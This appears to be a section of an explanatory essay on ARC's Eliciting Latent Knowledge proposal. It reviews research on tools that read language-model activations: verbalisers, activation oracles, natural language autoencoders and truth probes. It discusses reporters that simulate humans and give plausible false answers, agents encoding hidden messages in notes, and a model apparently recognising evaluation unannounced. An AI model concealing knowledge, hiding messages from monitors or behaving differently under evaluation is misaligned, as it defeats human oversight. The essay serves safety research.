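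A reader of the contest results suggested a variation that relies on such conversions directly. A map would convert each predictor's internal values to those of the next weaker predictor, and a single reporter would read the weakest predictor's values. The map could simulate what the weaker predictor would have inferred instead of translating the stronger one's latent knowledge. The reader thought this less dangerous because the weaker predictor is only slightly simpler, but a sudden jump in ability between two predictors would bring the problem back.

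### Asking reporters to agree

Another way to look for what separately trained reporters share is to check where they agree. ARC warns that this may favour human simulators, and the warning applies even when some of the reporters are honest. Suppose three of ten reporters are honest translators and seven are human simulators. When a thief hacks the camera, the translators report that the diamond is gone and the simulators report that it is safe. Each simulator agrees with six of the other nine reporters and each translator with only two, so selecting for agreement removes the translators.

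If the seven dishonest reporters instead made unrelated mistakes, for example by each picking at random from a hundred plausible accounts of what had happened, the three translators would almost certainly form the largest group. But human simulators make the same mistakes, because they all imitate the same kind of human watching the same video. Using a different predictor for each reporter wouldn't help, since the shared mistake doesn't come from the predictors.

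Agreement is better suited to removing hidden codes. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, a forum post that grew out of its author's work on ELK, considers an AI agent that must write down its internal state in ordinary language and then read it back. Training rewards the agent for encoding extra information in its choice of words. The post proposes training two such agents from different starting points and on different data. Both learn the ordinary meanings of words, but nothing pushes them towards the same code.

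Simply training the two agents together would let them develop a shared code. The proposal therefore compares each agent with saved copies of itself and the other agent, and penalises it for any phrase that either copy would be unlikely to write. This should remove wording that carries a private code while keeping ordinary description. The author expects the mechanisms for hiding information to remain, so the codes could return quickly once normal training resumed. The post proposes a test on networks that compress images of faces, but reports no results.

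This filter would not rule out a human simulator, whose answers are ordinary sentences that any agent trained on human language might write. False answers would be as likely to pass the filter as true ones.

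## Do current tools for reading language models depend on the model they read?

The specificity penalty relies on the assumption that an honest reporter needs much more information about its predictor's internals than a human simulator does. Researchers can examine this assumption in language models with existing tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. The *target model*, the one a tool reads, corresponds to the predictor. Its *activations*, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, correspond to the latent state, and the tool corresponds to the reporter.

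A tool can also behave much like the human simulator. It can infer the target model's input text from its activations, then answer from that text using the tool's own general knowledge. Researchers call this *text inversion*. The text replaces the video, and the tool's knowledge replaces the simulated human's. Such a tool can answer many questions correctly and still miss everything the target model has learned that the text doesn't contain.

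None of the experiments below uses the specificity penalty to train a tool. Researchers ran them to test whether the tools work, so any conclusions about ARC's proposal are inferences.

### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two established tools on simple factual questions, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. One tool, Patchscopes, copies an activation into a second model as it processes a request for a description. The other, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the second model to answer questions about activations. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model only the question and the original text. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

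| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave neither tool an overall advantage. To see whether a tool could recover the text by itself, the researchers trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary model that saw only the reconstructions averaged 0.64, against 0.61 for LIT reading the same layer. This doesn't prove that LIT reconstructs the text, but it means we can't use these questions to distinguish a tool that does from one that reads the target model's knowledge. ARC's two reporters tie on their training questions for the same reason.

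*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion deliberately. One model reconstructs the text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. This makes mistakes easier to trace, because anyone can compare the reconstruction with the real text. But the answering model can't report anything the reconstruction leaves out, just as someone watching the vault's video can't report what the video doesn't show.

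### Facts that the text does not contain

A stricter test needs facts that the target model has learned but that neither the text nor the tool contains. Millicent Li, who led the study of LIT and Patchscopes, and her colleagues created such facts by inventing people with six attributes each, including favourite food and country of origin. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people, then had the tools read its activations and name the attributes.

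In one version they shuffled the attributes so that a name gave no clue to them. The tools mostly did badly, and their answers matched the attributes a reader would guess from the name more closely than those the target model had learned. A human simulator would make the same kind of mistake. In another version they invented both the people and the attributes, so guessing could not work, and both tools scored zero on every question.

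The researchers also varied which model had learned the invented facts. Averaging their results over the six attributes gives these figures:

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0 | 0 |
| Target model and tool | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Tool only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

A faithful tool would score zero in the bottom row, because the target model had learned nothing about these people, but both tools scored slightly higher there than when the target model had learned the facts too. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the lower two rows come from a version with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The experiments also used only models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

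Better training seems to help. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LIT-style tools on about a million examples: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after an activation. They trained each tool on one model's activations and then used it, without further training, on copies of that model that had since learned something new.

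One test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. A second test used invented people with shuffled attributes. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5 per cent before training to about 14 per cent after. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 per cent, but the extra training data made no clear difference there.

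These results are better evidence that a tool can read a particular model's knowledge. The oracle had never seen the secret words or the biographies, and the text didn't contain them, so any accuracy beyond guessing must have come from the activations. But the fine-tuned open models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of direct questions about the invented people, nearly six times the oracle's success rate. Part of the gap may be because the activations the oracle reads don't contain every fact the model can state when asked. Karvonen and colleagues point out that simple classifiers fitted directly to activations reached only 25 per cent on a related dataset.

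The oracles also often give wrong answers confidently, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. In the vault, a reporter like this would sometimes detect a hidden theft but often be wrong about it.

### Reading another model's activations

If ARC's premise is right, a dictionary for one model should be of little use with an unrelated one. Some results seem to support this directly. Millicent Li and her colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations and asked it the factual questions about currencies and similar topics. It averaged about 0.08, compared with about 0.6 when one copy of Llama read another.

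But those questions can be answered from the text alone. Ministral's failure means it couldn't recover the text from Llama's activations, so a tool that only recovers text is also specific to the model it reads. ARC allows for this, since the human simulator has to decode the video from the latent state. The number of bits this decoding takes matters, though, because in the running example the proposal would favour the simulator if more than 500 of its 1,000 bits described how this particular predictor stores its video.

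Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared readers built from different models more thoroughly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They fine-tuned several models to explain the activations of one target, Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the task used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break an activation into a few active components, called features, chosen from a long list. Given a feature, the explainer described the text that activates it. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which hadn't appeared in training. Both scores are out of 100.

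| Model trained as the explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B (a different family) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning the activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

A much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, explained the target worse than a copy of the target did. Most of its difficulty seems to come from representing things differently, because its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first fitted a matrix to convert the target's activations into its own. Such a matrix is a crude way to translate between two models. It has tens of millions of entries for each layer, but nobody has worked out how many bits a useful one takes.

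The copy also learned faster. With 1,024 training examples per layer, 0.8 per cent of the full set, it had reached 71 per cent of its final score on feature descriptions, while Qwen had reached only 35 per cent of its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes advantages of this kind to architecture, because a copy of the target works in the target's representational space from the start, while any other model has to learn to align with it. The paper uses this explanation to argue against calling the ability introspection, but the explanation is also close to the point ARC needs, that different models store the same things differently.

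But Llama 3 8B did about as well as the copy, so a reader doesn't have to come from the exact model it reads. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles likewise kept working on fine-tuned copies they had never seen. An honest reporter can apparently work with many models closely related to its predictor. This is compatible with the specificity penalty as long as the simulator works with far more predictors. It is also encouraging for the contest entries that train a series of reporters on gradually stronger predictors, since those rely on small updates being enough.

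Belinda Li, who led the comparison of explainers, and her colleagues found the same advantage on two tasks about cause and effect, with Qwen3 8B as the target. In one, they replaced some of the target's activations with those from a different sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris, and the explainer had to predict the new output. A copy of Qwen predicted it exactly 64.0 per cent of the time, and Llama 54.1 per cent. In the other, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question and asked the explainer how the target's answer would change. The copy scored 83.4 per cent and Llama 58.1 per cent.

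The second gap is larger but less relevant to ARC's premise. The explainer in that task reads the question and the hint but no activations, so the copy may do better simply because it responds to hints as the target does. The three papers that supply the numbers so far, on text inversion, activation oracles and self-explanation, don't discuss ELK in their main text.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned from the same data to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that models' explanations of themselves helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models did,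 even stronger ones. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites a study in which models estimated their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they estimated other models'.

This disagreement matters less for the specificity penalty than it might seem, because an honest reporter has to read the latent state of a separate predictor and doesn't need a special view of itself. The experiments on activations are the ones that test this ability.

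### Scrambling the target's weights

A stricter control is to replace the target model with one that has learned nothing. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of check well known in 2018 by testing saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. Some kinds of map barely changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so those maps couldn't have shown what the classifier had learned.

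Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made scrambled versions of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They fitted a new autoencoder to each version and had another language model describe its features. They scored each description by how well someone could use it to pick out the words that activate the feature.

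In the largest model, the scores for scrambled and trained versions overlapped. The scores fell close to chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed the pattern in the input. The gap between scrambled and trained versions was wider in the smallest models.

The features did differ, but the usual scores did not reflect this. In the scrambled models, features at every layer tended to respond to one or a few words, while in the trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of words. A random network still passes on much of the structure of its input, so descriptions of the input fit the network quite well.

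Heap and colleagues fitted a new autoencoder to each network, whereas ARC's penalty would keep one reporter and change the predictor. Their result therefore doesn't measure how many models a finished tool works with. It is more relevant to the judge in ARC's test, who decides whether a reporter's answers look plausible. A judge with a standard like Heap and colleagues' would accept a description of the input regardless of what the predictor had learned.

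It also suggests a kind of alternative predictor that has a short description even when the network is huge, because a program can generate a scrambled network from a random seed and a short list of means and variances. ARC's squared norm would not capture this, because a network with weights of the usual size has a large norm however simple the program that generated it.

### Descriptions that identify an activation without being true

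Training favours the human simulator because of human labels, so a method that doesn't use them might avoid the problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic proposed one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

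This reward resembles the contest entries that tried to make a reporter's answers depend on the latent state, and it is open to the same objection: the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can depend on the activation without being true of it. A false description can earn as much reward as a true one if the reconstructor has learned what it stands for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions, although they found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

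There is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with the secret-word game. The experimenters fine-tuned three copies of a model, each with its own secret word, and gave all three the same text. The original model's verbaliser, applied unchanged to each copy, produced three different answers. Text inversion can't explain the difference, since the text was the same each time.

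*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to recover it. The description could still make a false claim about what the activation does. The paper argues for instead altering the activation and checking whether the target model then behaves as the description implies.

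Interventions test a claim only when the change has an effect that people can observe, and this limit matters for ELK. Suppose someone flips the slot for the diamond in the eight-slot predictor. If the camera has a clear view of the pedestal, the forecast video changes, which confirms what the slot means, but if the lens is covered, the video stays the same. People would have to establish the slot's meaning in the clear cases and assume that it is the same when the lens is covered.

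*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions can be matched almost perfectly to the activations they describe, but cautions against concluding much from this. A conversation can be told apart from others by a summary alone, so this result is evidence that a description captures the content of the text, but not that it draws on anything beyond the text.

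Further training doesn't necessarily make descriptions more truthful. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary NLA training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more details that the context didn't support. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser to describe the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single activation. On three families of models, it kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

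*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a related mismatch. Changing a claim in a description may greatly change the rebuilt activation even when the target model is hardly sensitive to whether the claim is true. The reverse can happen too. A careless edit that changes more than the claim in question can make the description look several times better grounded than it is.

The NLA experiments are a reason not to treat dependence on a model as a sign of honesty when assessing the specificity penalty. A verbaliser's answers can change with the target's weights, as the secret-word test shows, and still contain false claims.

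### Probes for truth

A *truth probe* is a much simpler reporter. It is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and researchers fit the weights so that the sum separates true statements from false ones. Contrastive Consistent Search, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no human labels. It looks for a probe that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. EleutherAI, a research group with a project on ELK, builds on this method. The group wants such methods because people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text isn't always true.

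Passing the consistency test doesn't show what a probe has found, though. A person fooled by the vault's camera also believes that exactly one of "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone" is true, so a probe for that person's beliefs would pass too. Training on labels leaves a similar doubt. Karvonen and colleagues' training data included questions about whether a statement was true, and an oracle can learn to answer those either by reading the target model's judgement or by recovering the statement and judging it itself.

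A probe also depends on the model it reads. It has one weight for each number in an activation, so it can't be used on a model whose activations have a different length. Even when the lengths match, the same position may mean something else in another model. But a probe for what people believe depends on its model in the same way as a probe for truth. Language models learn from human writing and very probably represent what people tend to say. A probe that reads that representation is a simulator that borrows the predictor's model of people, which is the kind the specificity penalty does least to expose.

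To separate the two kinds of probe, researchers need cases where they know both the truth and the mistaken answer. EleutherAI's "quirky" language models, which researchers fine-tuned to make systematic errors in particular contexts, provide some. Johnston and colleagues later tested their anomaly detectors on such models, with mixed results. But people understand these errors and introduced them deliberately, so they don't represent the vault's hardest cases, which no human would recognise.

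### How far people rely on these tools

Developers already use tools of this kind on their own models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used NLAs to examine the model and found cases where it seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated without saying so in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompts.

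Demand for such tools is growing as models put less of their reasoning into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations. The team also investigates incidents of unwanted model behaviour, and explaining them often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.
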